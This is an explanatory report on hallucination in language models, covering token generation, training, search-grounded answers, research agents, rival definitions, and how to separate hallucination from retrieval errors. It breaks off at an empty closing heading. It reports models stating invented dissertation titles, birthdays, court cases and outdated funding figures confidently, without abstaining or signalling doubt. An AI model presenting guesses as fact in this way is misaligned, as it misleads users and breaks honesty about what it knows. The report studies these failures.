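# Hallucination in AI-generated answers, and why they should not be the only source

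## How a generated answer is made

A hallucination is a claim that a large language model presents as fact but that neither its training data nor any document supplied to it supports. Such a claim is usually false, though occasionally true by luck. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also write the summaries that search engines now place above their results, so a person can read a generated answer without having asked for one. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026 and found such a summary on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see these summaries.

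### One token at a time

A language model composes text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives "apple" as a single token and splits "unbelievable" into three: "un", "believ" and "able". The list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, stays fixed from before training begins. Given any stretch of text, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary a probability that it comes next. Liu writes this as a function

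$$p_\theta : \mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{V}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $\mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}}$ the set of finite sequences of tokens, $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A page-long answer is several hundred such draws in a row.

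A model that continues text can answer a question when the text it is given leads to the answer. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, uses an unfinished sentence about the actress who played Rose in the 1997 film *Titanic*. The most likely continuation is Kate Winslet's name, which is the correct answer. The model chooses partly by chance, however, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a woman who, instead of turning left, turned "right", "around" or "back", all of which are plausible. Developers control this variation with a setting called temperature. A low value favours the most likely tokens, which suits factual questions, and a high value gives more varied text.

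The probability of a whole answer, tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Each factor here is the probability of a token given the text before it, and none measures whether the finished sentence is true. Truth affects the answer indirectly, to the extent that training has made true continuations more likely than false ones.

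*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues against blaming hallucination on word-by-word generation. People also speak one word at a time, and the paper's mathematical account of model errors does not depend on next-word prediction. Generating text in sequence can even help. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model, R1, which generates working before its answer, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. The working also consists of tokens, and each becomes part of the text that later tokens continue.

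### What the two stages of training contribute

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token. CSET gives the example of "Mary had a little lamb". The model starts from "Mary" and assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a program compares them with the word that actually follows. A calculation then adjusts the parameters slightly so that "had" becomes more probable, and the process moves on to the third word. By repeating this across a large part of the written internet, the model learns grammar and style. It also learns a great deal of content, because information such as who starred in *Titanic* helps it predict film reviews.

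Pre-training produces a set of numbers called parameters. OpenAI describes them as a record of patterns and says the model keeps no copies of the sentences it was trained on. The parameters do not store facts by source, so the system cannot show a reader where a fact recalled from pre-training came from.

A base model, which has only been through pre-training, is a poor assistant. CSET notes that it does not reliably follow instructions and reproduces the tone of the internet, including hate speech. Developers turn it into a product through post-training, in which they score candidate responses, or train another model to estimate the scores, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes this step as reweighting the pre-trained distribution according to an estimated reward. The model still generates text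 in the same way, but with different probabilities. Post-training removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions that the base model absorbed from its training text.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pre-training text carries no labels marking statements true or false, and that the usual tests of finished models score a guess higher than an admission of ignorance. In a May 2025 experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked three widely used models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek's model gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. None gave the correct title or the correct year, 2001.

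These replies came from the same calculation that yields Kate Winslet's name, and they are just as fluent and specific, with no hedging. The difference is how often the fact appears in the training text. Models seldom err on facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday, but the title of one computer scientist's thesis appears in few places. A reader cannot tell from the reply alone how often a fact appeared in training.

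### Answering from memory and answering from documents

The dissertation titles were closed-book answers, meaning the models generated them from information stored in their parameters during training, without looking anything up. For a search-grounded answer, the system first searches and gives the model the documents it finds, and the model then writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

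The model does not carry out the search itself. As Liu explains, it generates a piece of text in an agreed format that amounts to a search request. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the context, which is all the text the model has to work from at that moment: the question, any instructions and now the fetched material. Then the model carries on generating. Taken in order, the steps are these:

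1. The model writes a query, or several. Google, in its guidance for website owners, calls the second practice query fan-out: a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to separate searches for herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention.
2. A search engine looks for matches in its index, a database of pages that automated crawlers have already collected.
3. The engine ranks the matches, and the system selects some of them for the model. The selection can differ from what a person would see. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in Google's summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query.
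4. The model reads, in the sense that text from the selected pages enters the context. Much of that text may be irrelevant. In newer versions of its search tool, Anthropic has the model write a short program that filters the results first.
5. The model writes the answer, token by token.
6. The system attaches citations, usually links and sometimes the supporting passage as well.

Each step can go wrong in its own way. The fifth is the procedure already described, with more input text. A retrieved page makes wording that agrees with it more probable, but it does not rule out other wording, and the parameters still contribute to every token. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, therefore expects web search to improve accuracy without ending hallucination. One paragraph of a search-grounded answer may contain a sentence that follows a fetched page closely and another that relies more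 on training, both in the same confident prose.

An assistant that can search the web gives closed-book answers to some questions and search-grounded answers to others, sometimes within one conversation. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or basic science. Developers can shift that threshold through their instructions to the model.

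### When an agent repeats the steps

Anthropic estimates that a single-fact question typically takes one to three searches, while research that compares several things can take ten or more. Products sold under names like "Deep Research" are built for the second kind of work. They rely on agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop and choose each action based on the last result. A basic retrieval system fetches material once and then writes its answer, whereas an agent can rephrase a search that returned too little and run it again, or look up a name it has just found.

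Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such product as it stood in 2025. A lead agent makes a plan and starts several subagents, which research different parts of the question at the same time. The lead agent then combines their findings and decides whether to start more subagents. This approach works well for broad questions. For example, a single agent searching step by step failed to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the multi-agent system divided the task and found the answers. The multi-agent system outperformed the single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, but it used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

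*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which reader agents pull snippets from documents, an aggregator agent condenses the snippets into short reports, and a writer agent combines those into a long report. The writer works from summaries of extracts, and every layer is generated text, so a misreading in an early layer can carry through to the final report. Anthropic notes that one failed step can also send the agents in an entirely different direction.

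A system may also add citations after the text is written. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent goes through the finished report and the collected documents to work out where each citation belongs, so it is looking for support for sentences that already exist.

### One question by three routes

Take a simple question, the birth date of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory.

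A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, presumably with Shannon's Wikipedia article near the top. Google describes three stages of search, crawling, indexing and serving results, and none of them involves writing a statement about Shannon. The reader opens a page, finds the date and can judge whether to trust it from who published it, the surrounding text and perhaps the sources. Google is now more likely to show only this list when someone types a few keywords than when they ask a question. Xu and colleagues found a generated summary on only 9.5% of queries that were not phrased as questions.

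When asked about Shannon, a closed-book model returns a sentence with a date in it. The date is probably right because Shannon is famous, but the model gives no evidence for it. If the user asks for a source while search is switched off, the model only generates more text by the same method. An answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation would look just as finished, though it would be less likely to be right.

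Anthropic's documentation includes a sample response to this question that uses the search-grounded route. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date" and retrieves the Wikipedia article. It answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites the article with a link and a quoted passage, which the system limits to 150 characters. The passage contains Shannon's dates of birth and death but ends before any mention of Petoskey. The reader can therefore confirm the date from the passage but has to open the article to confirm the birthplace, although one citation covers both. Shannon's birth date is also a well-established fact, the kind that Anthropic says Claude usually gives without searching. The model could easily have answered the same question closed-book, and the main visible sign would have been the missing link.

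### Grounding, abstention and calibration

Google uses "grounding" as another name for retrieval-augmented generation. The word also describes individual claims. A claim is grounded if identifiable source material supports it, as the passage quoted beside Shannon's birth date supports that date. A grounded claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong or meant as a joke. Shao recounts a grounded but false claim from February 2025, when a Google AI Overview repeated as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

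A model abstains when it replies "I don't know", or similar, instead of answering. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It should have abstained, but in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o4-mini model abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The newer model gave nearly as many right answers, and when it did answer, it was right a little under half the time, compared with about a quarter for o4-mini.

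Calibration is the match between confidence and results. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of weather forecasting, in which it rains on about 70% of the days when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, about 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right, whether that confidence is stated in words or read from the model's internal probabilities. About three in ten of those answers are still wrong, and because calibration describes many answers taken together, it does not identify which ones. Someone using a chatbot normally sees only the tokens that were drawn, not how probable the alternatives were. Post-training can also make a model less well calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the pre-trained version was well calibrated, while the version that had gone through reinforcement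 learning, a form of post-training, was less so.

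## What counts as a hallucination

The made-up titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation are hallucinations under any common definition. Many other outputs are harder to classify, because some researchers define hallucination by falsehood and others by lack of support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. A developer who reports 40% fewer hallucinations could therefore mean fewer false statements or fewer unsupported ones.

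### How the term came into use

The word "hallucination" first had a favourable sense in computing. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to computer vision, where it described programs that sharpened a blurred image or filled in a missing part. Researchers later applied it to captioning systems that described objects absent from the picture, and to translation systems whose output had nothing to do with the source sentence. Ji and colleagues explain that the term was borrowed from psychology because a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text is similarly fluent enough that readers do not notice it at first glance.

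Many papers still use categories that come from summarization research. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define a summary as hallucinated if any part of it is unsupported by the document it summarizes. Anything a reader can infer from the document counts as supported. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material to it. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it. Another dated the election to 2016, which is extrinsic because the article gives no year.

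The year was correct, and the journalist's summary of the article also included it, so by this definition the journalist had hallucinated too. Maynez and colleagues call such additions "factual hallucinations" and accept them when they improve a summary. But they were rare. Trained annotators examined summaries that four systems and journalists had written of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong, so with the systems of 2020, the difference between unsupported and false statements had little practical effect.

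Ji and colleagues' survey defined the categories more precisely. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither confirms nor refutes. They apply this definition strictly, so if a model recites a person's email address that it memorised in training, the output is a hallucination when the address is not in the input, even if the address is real.

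### Definitions for chatbots

People often ask a chatbot a question without supplying a document, so it is unclear what the answer should be faithful to. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) address this in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* by proposing two new categories. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Their example is an answer claiming that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the model's own earlier statements. One of their examples is a summary that places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges, when the passage places it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this division.

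Together the two categories are broad enough to include some true statements. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asks a model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish. The model answers that the capital is Paris. They class this as a faithfulness hallucination, although the answer is true and the model has only failed to follow the instruction.

OpenAI uses a narrower definition, "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Ordinary usage is similar. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, quote a Merriam-Webster definition that speaks of a "plausible but false or misleading response". The OpenAI paper by Kalai and colleagues puts the idea in mathematical form. It divides the set of plausible outputs $\mathcal{X}$ into valid outputs $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The error rate of a model $\hat{p}$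 is the probability that its output falls among the errors:

$$\mathrm{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E}) = \Pr_{x \sim \hat{p}}[x \in \mathcal{E}].$$

A plausible output counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one plausible falsehood, regardless of where the model got the claim.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead define hallucination by groundedness, meaning consistency with the information the model had access to. They keep the old terms but redefine them, so that an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. Three of them, including Ji, also worked on the 2022 survey. The memorised email address was a hallucination under the survey's definition because it was not in the input, but it is not one under the 2025 definition because it was in the training data. Bang and colleagues argue that judging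 factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, whereas groundedness depends only on material the model has already received.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, under which an output is a hallucination if neither the knowledge in the model's parameters nor the documents in its context support it. A mathematical framework that *Innovation* (2026) attributes to Kalai and Vempala is stricter. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. Taken literally, that includes a correct sum that no article prints. The definition from Maynez and colleagues avoids this result because it allows for inference.

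Groundedness is difficult to test because most developers do not disclose what they trained on. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume nearly every advanced model has seen. They also ask about things that do not exist, which no training data could support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls the Wikipedia assumption a documented approximation. Fan and colleagues object that a long answer may draw on some other source, so a mismatch with Wikipedia does not prove that the training data lacked the claim. They instead require the model to cite its sources, then check whether each cited work exists and supports the claim. This test is practical, but it measures something different, since a true and widely known statement fails if the model attaches it to the wrong paper.

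### Truth and support

Whether a claim is true is separate from whether it is supported. A claim is supported if the training data or the supplied documents state or imply it.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916. Wikipedia gives the date. | A model with no information about a person's birthday guesses a date and happens to be right. |
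| **False** | Microscopic bees power computers. An April Fool's story made the claim. | Storyhouse is a Hong Kong bookstore known for its collection of novels. No such shop exists. |

The bookstore example comes from Bang and colleagues, who use it to illustrate extrinsic hallucination. All the definitions include that cell, but they differ on the other two cells that contain something wrong.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | True, unsupported | False, supported | False, unsupported |
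|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues; Ji and colleagues | The source document | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues | Real-world facts and the user's input | Only if it departs from the input | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| OpenAI | Real-world facts | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues; Fan and colleagues | Training data and input | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

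If training data contained only true statements, the cell for false but supported claims would be empty. Kalai and colleagues make this assumption in their proofs, so their lower bound on errors holds under either definition. Real training text contains many mistakes, so the two definitions give different totals.

The table also depends on the sources agreeing with one another. Bang and colleagues describe a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the document says they took place, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but Bang and colleagues class it as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input. Fan and colleagues doubt that such tests measure only hallucination, since the result also depends on how well the model follows an instruction to use only the supplied text.

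Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state the standard of comparison and a rule for conflicts. Let $C(y)$ be the set of claims in an output $y$, given in response to an input $x$. Let $W$ be the reference world, which might be a document, a database or the established facts, and let $P$ be the rule for deciding which source prevails. A function $T_{W,P}$ labels each claim true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if

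$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

The reply about Sherlock Holmes is a hallucination if $W$ is the Baker Street passage, but not if $W$ is the real world. The formula does not specify which $W$ to use, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but a researcher must name one to apply it.

The definition also leaves out claims whose truth is unknown. In one example, a model has a document explaining that the country of Freedonia is fictional, yet it states that Freedonia has two million people. The population figure is labeled unknown, so it would not be a hallucination by itself. A definition based on groundedness would include it because nothing supports the figure.

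Liu and colleagues also want to distinguish hallucination from cases where a model is uncertain but training has rewarded it for sounding sure. Their formula cannot do this because it refers only to the output. A wrong birthday fits the formula whether the model had learned the wrong date or no date at all.

### Hard cases

A model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, as OpenAI points out. Under OpenAI's definition, only the 364 wrong dates are hallucinations, even though the model had no better reason for giving the right one. Under the groundedness definitions, all 365 are hallucinations. OpenAI's approach has the advantages that a correct date misleads nobody and a grader with an answer key can score it. But the score then counts lucky guesses as correct answers. This hardly matters for birthdays, but half of all blind guesses on true-or-false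 questions are correct.

Many web pages credit Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb, but he improved on earlier designs. Huang and colleagues list this myth among their factuality hallucinations, and it also fits OpenAI's definition. Bang and colleagues would exclude it because they exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports. That exemption could be very wide, since almost any claim has a web page that supports it. Their best argument for it is that errors learned from the training data need a different remedy from errors caused by gaps in it. A model can learn to abstain where its data has a gap, but correcting the Edison myth takes better data or further training.

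Definitions of hallucination differ on whether an outdated answer counts. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. In December 2024, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model gives the dates of the Tokyo games in 2021. Paris had hosted the games since then, so the answer is false and counts as a hallucination under OpenAI's definition. It doesn't count for Bang and colleagues or for Fan and colleagues, because it matches what the model learned. The user is misinformed either way, but a newer document would fix the problem without any change to the model.

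Researchers disagree about whether an arithmetic slip counts as a hallucination. Suppose a model solving $2x + 3 = 11$ correctly reaches $2x = 8$ but then concludes that $x = 3$. Huang and colleagues class this as a logical inconsistency, which they include under faithfulness. Kalai and colleagues treat a miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt. Fan and colleagues instead class "1+1=3" as a failure of reasoning, a separate ability that needs separate tests. Their distinction is useful to developers, who can give the model a calculator. It is harder to apply for someone who sees only the finished answer, because a wrong number may come from a bad calculation or from no calculation.

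**An invented quotation can express a person's real view.** Suppose an economist has argued for a carbon tax for years, and a model supports the point with a sentence in quotation marks that she never wrote. The answer's claim that she favours the tax is true and supported, but its claim that she wrote those words is false and unsupported. All the definitions can cover the second claim, but only if the grader treats it as a claim. Liu and colleagues note that whoever designs the test decides how to divide an answer into claims. A grader who checks only the economist's opinion would pass the answer, and a reader who copied the sentence into an article would publish a fabricated quotation.

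Maynez and colleagues say that open-ended writing, such as a story, requires a model to hallucinate. Later definitions mostly avoid that conclusion. Kalai and colleagues make an exception for falsehoods in requested fiction, and a story does not present its events as fact. It is harder to say where the permission to invent ends. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish novelty that the prompt allows from invention that it does not. For example, if a user asks for a story that keeps to a sheet of facts, the model may invent dialogue but not details that contradict the sheet.

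Tang and colleagues gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and scored each response for both imagination and hallucination. Models that scored higher on imagination tended to score lower on hallucination. The correlation was negative on all 55 prompts where scores varied enough to calculate it, with a median of −0.63. Part of this may come from the scoring, since a response earns full credit for imagination only if it respects the prompt's constraints, but the researchers still found the pattern after adjusting for this overlap. Although the result is a correlation between models, it counts against the idea that a model must make things up in factual answers to write good fiction.

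### The dispute over the word

Several writers accept that the problem is real but object to calling it hallucination. Furze, in *What are AI hallucinations?*, reports the linguist Emily Bender's objection that hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model does not perceive anything. Bender and her collaborators prefer "undesirable output". They add that a system produces desirable and undesirable output in the same way, so the difference exists only for readers. Kalai and colleagues concede that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human hallucination but keep the word. Liu and colleagues consider the word so well established that replacing it is unrealistic.

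The US standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prefers "confabulation". Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) defines this as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to software. In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with an invented account, without intending to deceive. When a model supplies a title for a thesis it has no record of, the error is closer to confabulation than to a false perception. However, confabulation is also a diagnosis for human patients, so the term only partly answers the complaint. NIST's definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the model wrote earlier.

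The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 for the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A liar knows the truth and tries to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. Furze summarises their argument that a language model is at least a "soft bullshitter", because its designers built it to produce human-like text and not to track the truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about their article, quotes Frankfurt's observation that bullshit need not be false. The term therefore has the advantage of covering lucky guesses, which "confabulation" in NIST's sense does not.

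One objection is that chatbots may lack the intention that bullshitting requires. In the passage that Language Log quotes, Frankfurt holds that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater write in a *Correction* (2024) to their article that they are not confident chatbots have any intentions at all. The "soft" version of bullshit avoids this objection because it requires only indifference to truth.

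A more serious objection is that the label applies to everything a model writes. Shannon's birth date and the invented dissertation titles would both be bullshit, so a reader would still need another word for the titles. It is also doubtful that the finished products are indifferent to truth. Developers use post-training to remove common misconceptions, and Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is accurate.

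Calling a hallucination an "error" avoids psychological language. OpenAI does this when it equates a model's error rate on a test with its hallucination rate. But the word is too broad for some purposes, because it includes spelling and grammar mistakes, and too narrow, because it excludes lucky guesses. Shao, in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, classifies hallucination as misinformation, defined as content that contradicts the best available evidence. He treats it as a distinct kind because it does not come from a belief or a wish to persuade, so remedies designed for human communicators may not work.

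Furze argues that the word people choose affects which remedy they look for. People who think the model is hallucinating may try to correct its perception by showing it real sources, while those who think it is bullshitting will expect the underlying process to stay the same whatever sources it receives, and will make a habit of checking its answers. This is plausible as a point about expectations, but the word does not determine which remedy works. Liu and colleagues, who keep "hallucination", report that retrieval substantially reduces the problem on factual questions, but that models can still misread what they retrieve. These findings are a reason both to supply sources and to check the answer.

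### The working definition

In this report, a hallucination is a claim presented as fact without support in the supplied documents or the training data. This groundedness definition suits someone deciding whether to believe an answer because it includes guesses that turn out to be right. Myths and outdated statements that the model learned from its sources are factual errors rather than hallucinations, though they can do just as much harm.

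The groundedness definitions disagree about two cases. If a document says "Mars" and the model answers "Paris", the answer counts here as a failure to follow the document rather than a hallucination, because the training data can support it. An arithmetic error counts as a hallucination when the model presents the wrong result as fact, because nothing supports the result, regardless of how the model produced it.

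This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect training data. Most studies instead count something easier to observe, such as wrong answers on a test or claims that a cited page does not support. A rate based on wrong answers includes myths and leaves out guesses that happen to be right, while one based on citations can include true statements whose cited source doesn't support them. Each figure therefore needs a note of what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

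## How hallucination differs from a retrieval error

A retrieval error is a failure to find, select or rank the right source before the model writes its answer. A search-grounded answer can therefore be false even when every sentence in it follows from a page the system found, because the fault lies in the page or the search. A hallucination arises when the model writes the answer. The two errors look identical in the finished answer, so telling them apart requires comparing the answer with the text the model received.

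### What can go wrong at each step

| Step | Failure | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model answers from memory when the question needed a search | Retrieval error, sometimes with a hallucination as well |
| Indexing and access | The right page is missing from the index, or its website refuses the visit | Retrieval error |
| Query | The search terms are wrong or too vague | Retrieval error |
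| Ranking and selection | A poor page ranks first, or the system lists the right page and never opens it | Retrieval error |
| Page content | The page is out of date, false or satirical | Retrieval error if a better page existed, otherwise neither |
| Reading | The model misreads the page | Hallucination |
| Writing | The model adds a claim that no page makes | Hallucination, or neither if the training data support the claim |
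| Citing | The system attaches a real page that does not support the claim | Neither (an unsupported citation) |

The early steps account for many errors. *CIVI* (2026), a framework for diagnosing wrong answers about civic information, covers ten models that could search. On average, the model had not searched when it should have in 34.5% of the wrong answers, and it had searched but missed the authoritative page in another 37.6%.

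Even after a good search, an agent may fail to retrieve the page. In the single-agent system that *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines, websites blocked 13% of the agent's page visits, and another 3% returned no usable text. *AlphaEval* (2026) describes models that substituted outdated training data after a failed search and expressed no uncertainty. One answer gave a company's latest funding round as Series D when it had already reached Series F.

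An agent can open the wrong page even when its search has found the right ones. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a question whose answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. The search results included three of the four pages with the relevant evidence, but the agent instead opened a page listing the world's largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, includes one example of misreading a source and one of adding to a source. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the right passage but misread it, reporting that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. In another answer, the tool cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does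 not exist. The claim seems to have come from a 1996 court decision the tool had retrieved, so the model may have attached a real sentence to an invented paragraph.

### The fixed-documents test

An investigator can locate the fault with two checks. The first is whether the answer follows from the retrieved documents, regardless of whether it is true. The second is whether the error disappears when the investigator supplies the right document and runs the model again.

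| | Error disappears with the right document | Error remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer follows from the retrieved documents** | Retrieval error | The model misreads the right document, or the answer key is wrong |
| **Answer does not follow from them** | Hallucination that poor retrieval helped to cause | Hallucination that better retrieval does not cure |

An answer in the bottom row needs one more check, because the model may have used something it learned in training. Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, but they can ask the model the same question without documents. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) credits a model with a belief only if it gives the same answer to several phrasings of the question and rejects the alternatives. A guess is less likely to pass this test, as the three different birthdays for Adam Kalai illustrate.

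Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, turn the first check into a formal rule. For each answer, a grader records three values, each 0 or 1. The value $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $g$ is 1 if the retrieved passages support it, and $r$ is 1 if the search found the passage that the question's writer had in mind. The rule then assigns each failure to one class:

- hallucination if $g = 0$;
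- retrieval error if $g = 1$, $c = 0$ and $r = 0$;
- reasoning error if $g = 1$, $c = 0$ and $r = 1$.

Support comes first in this rule, so an unsupported answer is a hallucination even when it is correct. Butler and Butler justify this on the grounds that lawyers must be able to verify a conclusion as well as reach it. The rule also counts true statements from the model's memory as hallucinations, which this report's definition does not.

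*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reverses the order of the checks. If the retrieved text lacks the necessary information, its rule classifies the error as a retrieval failure, whatever the model did afterwards. The rule identified the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers, although each of those had a single planted cause and real errors often have several. The two rules give different results when a model receives irrelevant passages and invents an answer. Butler and Butler would call this a hallucination, while the other rule would classify it as a retrieval failure. Each label is correct about part of what happened, so the table above gives the case its own cell.

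A large share of real errors may involve both poor retrieval and hallucination. Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and ran two language models with three different retrievers over 4,876 passages from a judges' manual. With Google's retriever, 18% of GPT-5.2's answers lacked support in the passages, compared with 3% with a retriever called Kanon 2 Embedder. The model and the questions were the same, so worse passages apparently led GPT-5.2 to invent more. The size of the gap warrants some caution because Butler and Butler's company, Isaacus, makes Kanon 2 Embedder, and GPT-5.2 also graded the answers.

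### Glue on pizza and an invented court case

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the wording, including "about 1/8 cup", to a Reddit user's post from 11 years earlier.

The advice to put glue on pizza follows almost word for word from that post, and the glue would very probably disappear if the model were given an ordinary pizza recipe instead. By this test, the advice was a retrieval error. One could argue that the model misread the post, since a joke does not assert what its words state, but the sentence it repeated was in the post.

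Google reached a similar diagnosis in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the episode. The company maintained that its summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate'" and blamed most errors on misunderstood queries, misunderstood web language or a shortage of good pages. Its second example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had written seriously about this, and the summary linked to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. This account obviously serves Google's interests, but it fits both cases, and the company's fixes included limits on satire and on forum posts as sources of advice.

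Fortune (2024) reported that the glue advice still sometimes appeared, and according to 9to5Google, the summaries were now drawing on news articles about the original mistake. Those articles reported the advice as a blunder and did not support following it, so the later answers were misreadings of the retrieved documents rather than retrieval errors like the original.

An invented court case gives the opposite result. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Suppose the chatbot wrote such a citation closed-book, with no retrieved documents to hold fixed. The citation has no support anywhere, since the training data cannot contain a decision that no court issued. Giving the model access to a legal database might lead it to drop the case, but the original mistake would still not be a retrieval error, because there was no right document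 for a search to find.

Some legal answers contain both a retrieval error and a hallucination. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but Wilgarten is fictional, and a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The researchers suspect that the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. Retrieving an irrelevant case was a retrieval error, and crediting the opinion to Wilgarten was a hallucination because nothing in the case mentions him.

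### When the documents do not contain the answer

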